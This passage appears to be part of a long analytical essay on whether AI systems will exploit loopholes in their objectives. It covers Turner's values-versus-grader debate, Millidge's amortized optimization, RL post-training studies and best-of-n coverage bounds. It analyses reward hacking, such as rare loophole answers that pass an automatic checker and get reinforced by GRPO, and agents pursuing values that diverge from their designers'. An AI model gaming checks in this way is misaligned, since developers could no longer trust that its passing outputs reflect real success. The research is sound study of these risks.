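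Turner grants that an agent with values suffers from the optimizer's curse but argues that its severity varies. Someone choosing between three research directions may pass over the best one because of a bad mood. Turner thinks that "the distribution of plans I consider involves relatively small upwards errors", so the occasional serious mistake is unlikely to be fatal. An AI that valued diamonds would likewise consider "a distribution of plans far removed from the extreme upwards errors" that ruin evaluation-child.

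The evidence for people comes from everyday experience, which is reasonable evidence for planning on a human scale. But people compare a few plans at a time, mostly of familiar kinds. In the earlier examples, the best of three options with normal errors was overestimated by only 0.85, and the best of a million plans with t-distributed errors by about 140. Turner's experience with three research directions gives no information about which of these situations a far more capable planner would face.

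For the AI, Turner relies mainly on reflection to keep the errors small. He also relies on the AI's training, which would have made it good at thinking of ways to produce diamonds but given it no practice at attacking its own judgment.

Two of Turner's own examples show that errors can become systematic without anyone intending it. In the first, a reader imagines that value-child picks up some popular neuroscience, concludes that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, and asks a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen but maintained that value-child was not looking for mistakes. In the second, a person's desire for luxury goods produces a plan to buy a golden laptop, presented as a way to stimulate the economy and so help people. One value has shaped the plan to appeal to another, much as a grader-optimizer shapes plans to appeal to its grader. Turner compares this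 to motivated reasoning and expects it to disappear once an agent is smart enough for its values to bargain with one another.

### The planning sketch

Turner also wrote a short piece of pseudocode for an agent that values diamonds, with the warning that it leaves a lot out. The agent is meant to work as follows:

1. Start with a plan to do nothing, and predict how many diamonds it leads to.
2. Have a generative model propose five changes to the plan.
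3. Predict the consequences of each changed plan in turn, and keep the first one that leads to more diamonds.
4. Repeat until none of the proposed changes helps.
5. Carry out the plan, which may itself involve a different kind of search.

(The printed code has two slips. It predicts the consequences of the old plan where it should use the changed one, and it carries out the plan after a single batch of five changes. The steps above follow Turner's comments in the code.)

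This agent never takes a maximum over all plans. In a single round, drawing five changes gives it the same protection as a quantilizer with q = 20%. But the limit multiplies with each round, as it does in repeated quantilizing, so after 20 rounds a particular sequence of changes can be about 95 trillion times as likely as it would be under the generative model alone. Small steps keep the agent near familiar plans only if it takes few of them, or if the generative model keeps producing sensible changes however strange the plan has become.

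Errors can also build up. Suppose the agent has already found the best plan available, and every further change would reduce its total by one diamond. Its prediction for each change has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of one diamond. About 16% of the changes will then look like improvements. Each time the agent accepts one, its predicted total rises by about 0.5 on average and its actual total falls by 1.

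| Changes proposed per round | Chance that none looks like an improvement | Average number of harmful changes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42% | 1.4 |
| 20 | 3.2% | 31 |
| 50 | 0.018% | 5,600 |

In every row, the agent wants real diamonds and is not trying to fool itself, and the errors are light-tailed. The first row turns out well because, with only five proposals, the agent soon runs out of apparent improvements. A more capable planner that considered more options per round would lose this protection.

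Turner anticipated a version of this worry. In an imagined dialogue, he has Nate Soares of MIRI object that becoming smarter looks a lot like considering more options, so a self-improving agent would seem to bring the curse back. Turner answered that an agent that cares about diamonds does not want to become "smart" in a way that makes it delude itself, and will decline to do so if it can predict that outcome.

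In the example, this answer works if the agent knows how unreliable its predictions are. If it accepted only changes with an apparent gain of at least three diamonds, it would stop immediately 99.8% of the time, even with 50 proposals per round. But if the errors had a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and the agent took them to be normal, the same rule would stop it immediately only 49% of the time. Turner's essays quote a warning from Arbital that correcting for the curse fails when the agent's estimate of its own errors has large flaws. Reflection therefore reduces the need for a tail assumption only to the extent that the agent's own tail assumption is accurate.

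### Whether strong selection causes the same trouble anyway

The researcher Rohin Shah accepted Turner's criticism of agents that try to trick an evaluator, but doubted that it favoured values-executors. He argued that any AI system capable enough to be very useful must carry out strongly selected plans, however it works internally, and that the results will be bad if the selection is slightly off target. A grader-optimizer would trick its grader, while a values-executor would have different values from those its designers wanted.

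Shah's example was an "almost-value-child" who values doing challenging things that require hard work. He enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades, without deceiving himself or anyone else.

Shah was also unconvinced that an agent is safer because it compares only two or three plans. Those plans are not random, so the argument has to explain how the agent came up with them. The agent might consider only plans like ones that people have tried before, which Shah thought would improve safety until people wanted new kinds of plans. It might draw on some safe subset of plans, but then someone has to say what that subset is. Its values might select the plans, in which case safety depends on whether those values are right. Or the plans might not be strongly selected at all, in which case the agent would not be very capable. This is the debate's fullest account of what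 an argument that relies on prior coverage has to explain.

Turner replied that Shah had applied to values a conclusion that holds only for graders. A single error in a grader can be disastrous because the agent searches for it, but a flaw in a value need not matter. For example, someone could have a value that took complete control whenever they saw a certain QR code, and their life would probably turn out much the same because they would hardly ever see it.

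That is another coverage claim, because it depends on the QR code staying rare. Shah answered that designers should worry about a different kind of flaw. They might reward an AI for a plan that produced pictures of diamonds, mistaking the pictures for real diamonds. The AI would then value pictures, and this value would operate all the time. Or they might reward it for wanting to make pretty, transparent rocks, which would lead it to make diamonds at first but, much later, to fill the universe with clear quartz.

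Another commenter asked whether slightly strengthening the candy value could suddenly make killing everyone and taking their candy attractive. Turner agreed that such abrupt changes were possible and called them a key source of danger. He thought many changes to an agent's values would be harmless, and that the important thing was to learn which ones.

### Whether the sketch is a grader-optimizer

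Shah was surprised by the pseudocode because it looked like an ordinary agent that searches for plans with a high rating. The generative model and the loop propose changes, the diamond shard rates them, and the agent keeps those that rate higher. Shah asked what would have to change to turn this agent into a grader-optimizer.

At first Turner suggested replacing the shard that responds to predicted diamonds with one that responds to the predicted output of a diamond grader. Shah noted that everything else in the planner would stay the same, so the search would be no more adversarial than before. It was also not obvious that the new agent would do badly, because it might still make diamonds if the grader gave low ratings to plans that would trick it.

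Turner added that the generative model, which proposes plans, would also differ. An agent rewarded for raising the grader's output would have learned tricks for doing so and would readily propose studying how the grader works, while an agent rewarded for diamonds would propose plans involving diamonds. Turner compared this to a vegan activist and a businessman, who think of different plans as well as judging plans differently.

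This is the strongest support Turner gives for the coverage premise, and it makes the argument depend on training, because the values-executor is safer only as a result of what its training led it to think of. Shah objected that the essays compare the two designs without discussing their training histories, so they do not show that training would produce the better one. Turner replied that a separate account covers this, in which developers fine-tune a pretrained model by rewarding it when it collects diamonds. The essays say that this account leaves real questions open.

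During the exchange, Turner admitted that he had no satisfactory definition of a grader-optimizer and relied on examples instead. A reader later suggested that in people the grader is roughly the feeling that something is a good idea, and that it is nearly a tautology that people do what they feel motivated to do. If so, having a grader does not distinguish grader-optimizers from agents with values, and the comparison depends on how each generates its plans.

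Turner also guessed at how the two of them would rate the difficulty of each step.

| Step | Turner | Shah, as Turner guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Getting an agent to aim at a grader's output | Very, very hard | Hard |
| Making that aim lead to good results | Extremely hard | Very hard |
| Getting an agent to have the intended values | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Making those values lead to good results | Hard | Hard |

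Charles Foster defended Turner's side. He argued that designers of a grader-optimizer have to make the agent care about the grader's output and also build a grader that it cannot exploit, while designers of a values-executor only have to make it care about diamonds. Shah replied that designers of a values-executor still face the second task, because they have to judge the agent's behaviour correctly during training to give it the right values. If they can be fooled by a picture of diamonds held up to the camera, he argued, they will train an agent that likes pictures.

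By the end, the two largely agreed on what was at stake. Foster thought that understanding an agent's reasons for its decisions would help with either design, but still found values-executors more promising, though not obviously so. Shah pointed out that people often do not know what they want an AI to value, and would choose a grader-optimizer over a values-executor to help work that out, if those were the only two options.

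### Errors by the agent's standard and by ours

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argued that the conflict remains in Turner's design and only seems to vanish because Turner's description leaves out the programmer. The programmer wants diamonds as the programmer understands them, and the AI values diamonds as the AI understands them. If the two understandings differ, the AI may find what it regards as a brilliant new way to make diamonds, and the programmer will see it exploiting an edge case. In the design with a grader, the same mismatch exists between the programmer and the grader.

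Separating two kinds of error makes the disagreement clearer. Let U be the agent's rating of a plan, W the plan's real worth by the agent's own values, and V its worth by the standard its designers meant. The total error is then

U − V = (U − W) + (W − V).

The first bracket contains what the agent itself would count as mistakes, such as asking a friend to perform brain surgery. Turner's argument applies here, since a reflective agent wants this bracket to be small. The second bracket is the gap between the agent's values and ours. An AI that likes any clear stone might plan for a million quartz crystals, with U and W both at a million and V at zero. Thinking harder about its own errors would not change the plan, because the plan is not a mistake under its own values.

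Turner answered this objection with the example of a child who likes mocha and has a parent who likes latte. The child is not searching for differences between their tastes. Foster similarly noted that a values-executor has no particular incentive to widen the gap between its values and ours. Both are right about what the agent is trying to do, but choosing plans with a high W can still favor plans where the gap is large. The effect on V is the same as when choosing plans with a high U, with W − V in place of the error. If W − V had the heavy tail of the earlier example and were independent of V, a very wide search would raise W enormously and leave V close to that of a random plan.

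Turner accepts that an AI that values paperclips will choose plans that are bad for people, but attributes this to the AI taking power and resources from them rather than to the optimizer's curse. This distinction matters little for preventing loopholes, because the quartz plan is a loophole under either explanation. Turner's argument shows why an agent would avoid fooling itself, but not why it would avoid exploiting differences between what it values and what its designers meant.

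Byrnes also thought that Turner was really objecting to simple, unchanging graders that face an enormous range of plans. A grader built from a billion examples could lose a few of them and work just as well, so tolerance of small flaws is not unique to shards. After the two talked, Turner attributed the apparent disagreement to unclear writing and narrowed the definition of grader optimization to the one given above.

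### Whether mature agents turn habits into goals

One commenter accepted the shard account of most human behaviour but expected capable agents to outgrow it. In the commenter's example, a pandemic closes the school and value-child goes to live on a tropical island with a grandmother who never disciplines him. He no longer has the classroom cues that set off his habits, and he has plenty of distractions and no deadline for watching recorded lectures. If he has only habits, he will get nothing done until new ones form, but if he is clever, he will notice that his old habits all tended towards hard work, adopt hard work as an explicit goal, and plan for it.

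The commenter thought exploitation would begin at this point. An agent that studies its habits and works out what they are for ends up with a formula for its values, and the formula may differ a lot from the habits. A kind person with many separate inclinations not to kill, to cheer people up and to be a good friend might combine them into utilitarianism and become a well-meaning extremist. Likewise, an AI might decide that it really cared about humans for the sake of something more abstract that does not require humans to exist.

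This objection challenges the third premise, that values guide the agent's planning without becoming its target. Turner partly answers it in his reply to the imagined Soares, where he argues that an agent that already cares about diamonds would avoid rewriting itself if it could predict that the change would lead to fewer diamonds. But an agent that turns its habits into a goal may believe that it is coming to understand its values better, and so predict no loss. This happens with some people, who reason their way from ordinary decency to an uncompromising principle. How often AI systems would do the same is an empirical question that neither side's thought experiments can settle.

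### Whether local search does the work

Another comment agreed with much of Turner's picture but attributed the safety to features any agent could have. The agent searches locally, so its plans stay close to some starting distribution. It generates plans with learned heuristics that may miss some ways of getting reward. It can predict its own distractions, and it is pursuing something good. These are all matters of degree, and the commenter thought dividing agents into two kinds made it harder to see which features mattered.

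If this is right, Turner's argument is closely related to the case for quantilizers and KL penalties, and it needs the same kind of evidence about the starting distribution. Turner resisted the comparison, arguing that a values-executor could end up considering some "crazy impressive plans", so closeness to a starting distribution was not a natural way to describe what kept it safe. Turner still saw a real difference between an agent that aims at high evaluations and one whose plans happen to get them.

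Quantilizers and KL penalties restrain a system however poor its judgment, whereas Turner wants the agent to be free to move far from any base distribution and trusts its judgment to avoid the dangerous regions. Such an agent could be much more useful, but if its judgment is wrong, there is no equivalent of Taylor's bound to limit the expected harm.

Another reader said that people who consider more plans, and search more widely, are more likely to find a brilliant one but also more likely to act on a terrible one that looks good. The reader suggested that at some point it no longer makes sense to deny that someone who searches this widely is a grader-optimizer. Turner answered that the search would still be a side effect of caring about something else. Such a person might be curious to see the highest-rated plan, but would not want to carry it out just because of its rating.

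### What Turner has kept and narrowed

*Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* argues that researchers should stop thinking in terms of argmax over all plans, because it is "not a limiting model of realistic embedded intelligence". It makes a good case for this, since no physical agent can examine every plan and a sensible one chooses which plans to consider. But an agent that examines a tiny fraction of all plans can still find a loophole, as the planning sketch does with 50 proposals per round.

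Turner explains in a disclaimer on the website version of the argument that values are a natural way to express good behaviour and graders are not. The disclaimer distinguishes this from the claim that an AI behaves well if one assumes it is aligned. Turner later reread one of the essays and was still excited about it as a "medium-sized insight" into how agents think. The agents Turner had in mind were humans, some of the time, and perhaps eventually language models explicitly trained or prompted to act as agents.

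### Assumptions in Turner's argument

| Assumption | Status |
|---|---|
| Tails | Stated for people, whose plans involve "relatively small upwards errors". Turner extends it to reflective AI systems, which would have to know how unreliable their own predictions are. |
| Independence | Not stated in these terms. Turner describes a values-executor's errors as noise, but accepts that an adversary or a competing value can make them systematic. |
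| Prior coverage of loopholes | Stated, and argued for from reflection and from what training would lead the agent to think of. The argument covers plans that fool the agent by its own standard, but not plans that exploit a gap between its values and ours. |
| Prior coverage of good plans | Needed for the agent to be useful. Turner expects values-executors to find impressive plans, and the planning sketch leaves this to the generative model. |

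## Millidge's argument that trained networks repeat learned solutions

Turner's sketch of a planner relies on a learned model to propose sensible plans. Beren Millidge's argument relies on learning even more heavily. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post written at the AI safety company Conjecture, Millidge points out that most neural networks, when people use them, apply a mapping they learned in training rather than search for high-scoring answers. Classic warnings about AI mostly describe systems that search, so those warnings may not apply to these networks.

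In the post, Millidge concludes that the two kinds of system probably differ a lot in safety, that the learned kind is "likely much safer overall", and that researchers should be clear about which kind they mean. Millidge does not conclude that AI systems will leave loopholes alone.

### Direct and amortized optimization

A direct optimizer works out the best action afresh in each situation. If U(s, a) is the score of action a in situation s, then

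action = the a with the highest U(s, a).

A chess program that plans ahead is the standard example. It tries out moves from the current position, then the replies to those moves, then the replies to those replies, and picks the move that leads to the best results. It needs only the rules of chess and a lot of computing power, and it can play better the longer it searches.

An amortized optimizer learns from solved examples instead. Let f be a network with adjustable parameters φ, and let L(y, f(x; φ)) measure how far its output for a problem x is from the known solution y. Training looks for

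φ\* = the φ with the lowest average L(y, f(x; φ)) over the examples.

From then on, the answer to a new problem x is f(x; φ\*). (Millidge's own formulas describe Bayesian inference; these follow a reader's simplification.) The method is called "amortized" because it spreads the large amount of computation used in training over many uses that each need little.

A language model fits this description. Here x is the text so far, y is the token that came next, and L is large if the model gave that token a low probability. The model produces each token with one pass through its network, without comparing whole answers by their scores. A chess network of this kind could suggest a move immediately, but only after training on millions of games.

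Direct and amortized optimizers differ most clearly when computing power is unlimited. A direct optimizer would find the highest-scoring action, even if it was a loophole, whereas an amortized one would arrive at the Bayesian posterior, the distribution over solutions that its training data support.

Reinforcement learning can be amortized too. Many methods use rewards only to adjust the network during training, and the trained network then repeats and generalizes whatever behavior earned reward. Millidge thinks shard theory, which underlies Turner's account of values, describes agents like this.

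### The safety claim and its condition

As an argument about loopholes, Millidge's claim becomes:

1. A trained network applies a learned mapping and does not search for high scores while in use.
2. More computing power and better algorithms bring this mapping closer to the posterior.
3. The posterior does not "assign significant probability mass to unsafe outcomes".
4. The network seldom misgeneralizes by giving unsafe outcomes much more probability than the posterior does.
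5. Therefore the network will seldom use a loophole, and more computing power will make this rarer still.

The third premise assumes prior coverage. The post states it only as a condition, and Millidge offers no evidence that real training data meet it. If they don't, the second premise becomes a reason for concern, because a better-trained network would reproduce the loopholes more faithfully.

Millidge does give a reason for the fourth premise, which is that generative models follow scaling laws, smooth curves that relate a model's average prediction error to its size and training data. Millidge therefore expects that developers could, at least in theory, predict before release how an amortized system would behave in unfamiliar situations, and that it would behave much as it had before. One reader agreed that larger models would misgeneralize less, but doubted that curves measured on familiar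 data could show how much less.

Average error also reveals little about rare events. Suppose the training data contain no loopholes, but a model gives them a total probability of one in 1,000. This raises its average loss by only 0.001 nats per response. Developers would hardly notice the difference on a scaling curve, but a service that answered a million questions a day would use a loophole about 1,000 times a day.

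The coverage premise also limits what the system can do. Some people have suggested asking a future language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to align AI. In a footnote, Millidge argues that this cannot work even in theory, because the model learns to imitate its data, which contain only people's speculation about what such a textbook might say. So if a model misses new loopholes because its training data don't contain them, it will miss new solutions for the same reason. Developers who want new solutions have to get them from another source, which may also supply new loopholes.

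### Where the learned solutions come from

A reader of *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* objected to its account of unlimited computing power, arguing that someone training an agent by reinforcement learning would use extra computing power mainly to generate more experience, and only secondarily to fit existing data more closely. Unless something kept the agent away from certain states, its experience would eventually include the bad solutions that a direct optimizer would find, and the network would learn to produce them. Removing these solutions from the data might be as hard as keeping them out of a direct optimizer's search.

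Millidge's one long reply in the discussion was to a different reader, but it is consistent with this objection. In it, Millidge agrees that agents in large environments often have to explore actively to reach all the useful states, and that rewarding them for finding new information generally helps.

The objection applies even when exploration is limited. Suppose a model exploits a loophole in one of every million responses, and those responses outscore all others. For each problem, a developer samples 1,000 responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. The developer then trains the model to imitate the responses kept, and repeats the process with the new model.

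| Rounds of training | Share of single responses that use the loophole |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 3 | Over 99.99% |

If the model imitates perfectly, each round multiplies the effective number of draws by 1,000, so three rounds are equivalent to picking the best of a billion responses. The final model answers without searching, so it fits the definition of an amortized optimizer, but it has learned to repeat the result of a very large search. Programs in the style of AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, improve through a similar loop, in which a network learns from the moves that a search selects.

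RLHF amortizes the search for high-reward responses, while best-of-n repeats the search for every question. Another reader pointed out that the overoptimization curves of Gao and colleagues have different formulas for the two methods, so amortizing does make a difference. With both methods, though, the curve rises and then falls.

The third premise is therefore most plausible for solutions that people wrote and checked. When a proxy score selects the solutions, the training data are already optimized for that score, so it again matters how heavy-tailed the errors are and whether the errors depend on true value.

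### Search in and around the network

The first premise has exceptions too, and Millidge acknowledges most of them. Millidge thinks the most likely form of advanced AI is a mostly amortized hybrid, but is highly uncertain about this. In AlphaGo, one part suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and another searches ahead from there. People also combine the two approaches, relying on habit for familiar tasks and planning for tasks that are new and important.

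A language model can search by writing out its reasoning. Millidge says in another footnote that prompting a model to reason step by step brings out a very basic form of planning. Reasoning models now do this at great length, so the first premise describes them less well than it described the language models available when Millidge wrote.

Search could also develop inside a network during training, because for some problems the best way to predict the solution is to work it out. AI safety researchers call a network that learns to do this a mesa-optimizer. Millidge thought this would be difficult for current networks, because a single pass has a fixed length and cannot loop or branch as a tree search does, but he noted that this might change. A search could also extend over many passes, with earlier tokens carrying information to later ones. One commenter thought Millidge was too confident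 about what search requires, and saw language models' success at imitating purposeful people as a sign that something close to search happens within a single pass. Another replied that learned rules of thumb could produce the same behaviour.

Developers can also build the search themselves. A commenter gave the example of AutoGPT, an early program that had a language model pursue goals in a loop. Millidge has since predicted that AI systems will become hybrids like AlphaGo, and that these hybrids, rather than larger generative models, pose most of the danger. This narrows the safety claim to models that developers train on existing data and use without much search.

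### Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the base model

If reinforcement learning only made a base model's existing answers more common, developers could in principle learn which loopholes to expect by studying the base model. Researchers have tested this premise with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that has gained new abilities should score higher than its base model even when k is large.

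Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested base models, and versions of them trained with automatically checkable rewards, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows one training run of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, measured on the 2,000 competition problems used to train it.

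| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, a trained model failed four that the starting model could solve and solved one that the starting model could not. In a check of only two questions, Yue and colleagues found that a base model assigned the trained model's answers about the same probability as its own more typical answers.

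Other studies have found the same pattern. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, report that across their benchmarks more questions lost a correct solution than gained one. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model answered wrongly before training and correctly afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

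Other experiments have produced abilities that the starting model did not show. For *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) wrote puzzles in an invented programming language, so that no model could have seen solutions to them. A 4-billion-parameter model made 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles in one family and solved none. Training that rewarded only complete solutions failed because there were no successes to reinforce. The researchers instead began by giving partial credit for each test a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

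Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model from scratch, so they knew everything it had been trained on. The model had to reduce a string of letters to a single letter by applying replacement rules. The harder problems needed more steps than the model had room to write, unless it combined several rules into one step. At the two hardest levels, the starting model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts.

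Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with an existing language model, which had to simplify logic circuits. At four increasing levels of difficulty, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits within 16 attempts. The base model seldom solved any of these, even with 1,024 attempts. The trained model also correctly used a shortcut that training had never shown or required, in seven of the nine circuits where the researchers tested it. They conclude that the base model supplies weak components, which reinforcement learning combines into procedures.

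What a model learned earlier still limits what reinforcement learning can add. According to *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning helped a model link calculations into longer chains, but only if earlier training had included some short chains. A model that knew only the individual calculations did not improve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher gave guidance on problems near or beyond the base model's limit, and the trained models did better whether they had one attempt or 256. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on a stronger model's worked answers outperformed its base model at every number of attempts.

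Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in the training set-up. With an all-or-nothing reward and familiar problems, reinforcement learning mostly makes existing answers more common. With partial credit, outside guidance or tasks that reward combining skills, it can go beyond them. Yue and colleagues suggest that better exploration, or agents that interact with an environment over many turns, as coding agents already do, might also overcome the limit they found.

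Failing to solve a problem in many attempts also does not show that a model has no chance of solving it. Sun and colleagues drew 12,800 responses to test the starting model, while 450 steps of training at their usual settings would draw about 346,000. A solution with a probability of one in 100,000 would have only a 12% chance of appearing in the test but would appear about three times, on average, in training. Whether training creates a loophole or finds one this rare makes little difference to someone who relies on the base model to rule out loopholes, because thousands of samples from that model would probably have given no warning in either case.

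### Coverage in best-of-n sampling

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and search among its responses with best-of-n, which makes an amortized model part of a direct optimizer. Huang and colleagues worked out how the result depends on coverage. Let C be the coverage coefficient from the opening section, which is large if the base model seldom gives the responses that a better policy would. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's responses, and let rewards run from 0 to 1. Leaving out constant factors, the best of n draws falls short of the better policy by at most

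C × log(1/ε) / n + ε√n,

provided n is large enough compared with C.

The first term shrinks because more draws make it likelier that a good response is among them. The second grows because best-of-n can make any response up to n times as likely as before, including those the reward model overrates. The square root comes from a bound on the average error. Write P for the base distribution and Q for the distribution of winners. The average error under Q equals the average of (Q/P) × error under P, which is at most ε times the root-mean-square of Q/P under P. The mean square of Q/P under P equals the average of Q/P under Q, which is at most n, so the root-mean-square is at most √n.

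If C is 10 and ε is 0.001, the formula gives 0.70 for 100 draws, 0.08 for 2,700 and 1.0 for a million. A shortfall of 1.0 is the worst possible, so the guarantee rules out nothing at a million draws. Huang and colleagues also constructed cases where the loss grows roughly as √n. The result needs no independence assumption, and tails matter only through their effect on ε.

They also propose a method that penalizes χ² divergence while sampling. Its guarantee does not get worse with more draws. They tested it on the school mathematics problems from the opening section, giving a small language model up to 8,192 draws per problem. With the smallest reward model, best-of-n reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while the new method left it about the same. With the largest reward model, both methods raised accuracy by 12% to 13%, so improving the reward model made more difference here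 than changing the sampling method.

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) explains why pretrained models work well with such methods. It shows that next-token training tends to give a model good coverage of high-quality responses, even when its average prediction error would not suggest it. This makes good plans easier to sample but weakens Millidge's third premise. Next-token training heavily penalizes a model for giving very low probability to anything in its data. If people have written about ways to cheat a test, training pushes the model to cover those just as it does honest solutions.

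### Loopholes the base model already produces

Even if reinforcement learning only reweights solutions the base model can already produce, this gives no protection against loopholes among them. In the run by Yue and colleagues, training raised single-attempt success from 9.9% to 42.5% by making answers that passed the check more common. It would do the same for a loophole that passed the check.

Base models already get some answers right through unsound reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the school mathematics problems that the models found hardest. The base model solved 25 of these problems at least once, but for one of them, none of its correct answers had sound reasoning. The same was true of two out of 25 problems for the trained model.

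Most of these studies used a training method called GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each problem. It weights each response by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If eight responses in a group of 16 pass, each of the eight gets a weight of 1. If only one passes, it gets a weight of 3.9. So when every honest attempt at a hard problem fails and a single loophole succeeds, the loophole is reinforced almost four times as strongly as a success in a group where half the responses pass.

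Rarity does give some protection. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) uses rarity to explain why trained models lose some correct solutions. If a solution has probability w, a group of G responses misses it with probability (1 − w)^G, so groups of eight miss a 1% solution 92% of the time. A group in which every response fails gives the model little or nothing to learn from. Training on other problems also makes the model's answers less varied, and the rare solution may disappear before training reinforces it.

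Rare loopholes could disappear in the same way. But a loophole may work on every problem that uses the same checker, while a correct solution usually solves only one, so training has many more chances to find the loophole.

The letter-replacement experiment gives more encouraging evidence. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so an answer could contain an invalid step and still earn full reward. Reinforcement learning with GRPO still kept invalid steps rare, and the model came to rely on valid shortcuts. A simpler method, training the model to imitate all its successful answers, produced many more invalid steps. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain that GRPO strengthens whatever is more common in successes than in failures. Imitation copies everything in a successful answer, including steps that did not help.

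This explanation suggests that GRPO weeds out shortcuts that often fail but would strengthen an invalid step that reliably passed the check. How common such loopholes are therefore depends on the checker as well as the base model, and Millidge's argument does not account for the checker.

### Assumptions in Millidge's argument

| Assumption | Status |
|---|---|
| Tails | Not needed if the third premise holds. They matter when a proxy score selects the training solutions, a case the post does not analyse. |
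| Independence | The same. If the solutions with the highest scores tend to be bad ones, the network learns to repeat them. |
| Prior coverage of loopholes | Stated as an "if", without evidence that real training data satisfy it. Agents that generate their own data can violate it even if the original data were clean. |
| Prior coverage of good plans | Not needed for the safety claim. Millidge acknowledges that a model which only imitates its data is unlikely to produce solutions far beyond them. |

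## The argument that networks learn human concepts well enough

Millidge's argument is about how a network uses what it has learned. Another reply to the loophole argument is that networks learn what people mean accurately enough that the remaining errors don't matter. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) supports a version of this reply with an analogy to pictures of faces.

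Grace was answering Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile. In his example, an AI with every human value except an aversion to boredom might fill the future with repeats of one excellent moment. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose hardly looks human, yet image generators don't leave out noses. A child drawing from memory might do so, and someone writing down human values from memory could make the same kind of mistake, but Grace does not expect it from a network that learns from many examples. The post shows eight generated faces that were not cherry-picked, and all of them look normal. Grace once saw a generated face made of neon green goo, but guesses that developers could make such failures very rare.

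Grace uses d for the distance between the values a system learns and the human values it was meant to learn. Learning from a limited number of examples will leave some error. Training could also accidentally produce a system that pretends to share our goals while pursuing its own. Grace accepts that d would probably be too large in that case. Otherwise, Grace finds it plausible that "d is very small", and expects more data to shrink it further.

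The post presents all this as a gap in the usual case for catastrophe, and says that someone may be able to fill the gap. As an argument about loopholes, it needs an extra step:

1. With enough examples, a network learns a complicated human concept with little error on typical cases.
2. Human values are a concept of this kind.
3. Little error on typical cases means little error on the cases a system picks for their high scores.
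4. Therefore a system that picks plans by a learned score will seldom pick a loophole.

Grace's discussion of values gives evidence for the first premise and an analogy for the second. It does not mention the third.

### The "maximally-facelike image"

Nate Soares's reply to Grace included the line "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". Asked to explain, he agreed that AI systems can work out what a face is, but said that the most facelike thing they can come up with does not look much like a human face.

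A commenter found this confused. Grace's faces came from StyleGAN, a generator that turns a list of random numbers into an image. The commenter set every number to zero, its most probable value, and got an ordinary face. Another commenter replied that this was the wrong test, because someone who wants a really good essay wants the best one rather than the most probable one, so the output to examine is the one that scores highest for quality.

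A third commenter defended Grace, pointing out that modern image generators do not search for the image with the highest face score. More computing power makes their images more realistic, not more extreme. Soares's critics were right about how people use these generators. But his supporters were asking about a system that uses its learned concept to choose among plans, and a generator's success at drawing faces is weak evidence about such a system.

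Soares also objected that a system may understand a human concept without aiming at it. Several commenters agreed that a powerful AI would know what people value, and thought the difficulty was getting it to care. If they are right, the argument can fail even when d, measured as an error of understanding, is zero.

### Sampling and maximizing

The commenters were discussing three different operations: drawing an output at random from a distribution, searching for the most probable output, and searching for the output with the highest score on some measure.

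Even the first two give very different results. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and is tossed 100 times, the most probable sequence is 100 heads. It is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But more than 10²⁸ sequences have exactly 60 heads, so 100 tosses produce 60 heads about 8% of the time and practically never produce all heads.

Text behaves in a similar way. One commenter noted that the most probable essay under a language model is a single word or, after correcting for length, the same word repeated. Normal sampling doesn't produce this essay. A model can therefore have an excellent distribution and still give a useless answer when someone searches for its most probable output.

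Maximizing a separate score moves further from sampling. A face detector can learn to tell faces from other images without learning everything that makes an image realistic. If a search maximizes only the detector's output, nothing keeps the result realistic. Early attempts to produce images this way gave the nightmarish pictures known as DeepDream.

### Turning up the guidance

Some image generators combine the two operations. They start from a distribution over images and use a classifier to steer towards what the user asked for. Let P(x) be the probability of an image x, and let C(x) be the classifier's estimate of the probability that x shows a face. An idealized guided generator then produces x with probability proportional to

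P(x) × C(x)^w,

where w is the strength of the guidance. At w = 0 the classifier has no effect. At w = 1 an accurate classifier gives the true distribution of face images, by Bayes' rule. As w grows, the generator comes closer to maximizing C. This is the formula for the best model under a KL penalty, with log C(x) as the score and 1/w as β.

Suppose the classifier scores ordinary faces at 0.9 and a meaningless pattern at 0.9999. Before guidance, the pattern is a million times less probable than all ordinary faces combined, and other images don't matter.

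| Guidance strength w | Share of images showing the pattern |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.0003% |
| 100 | 3.6% |
| 131 | 49% |
| 200 | 99.9% |

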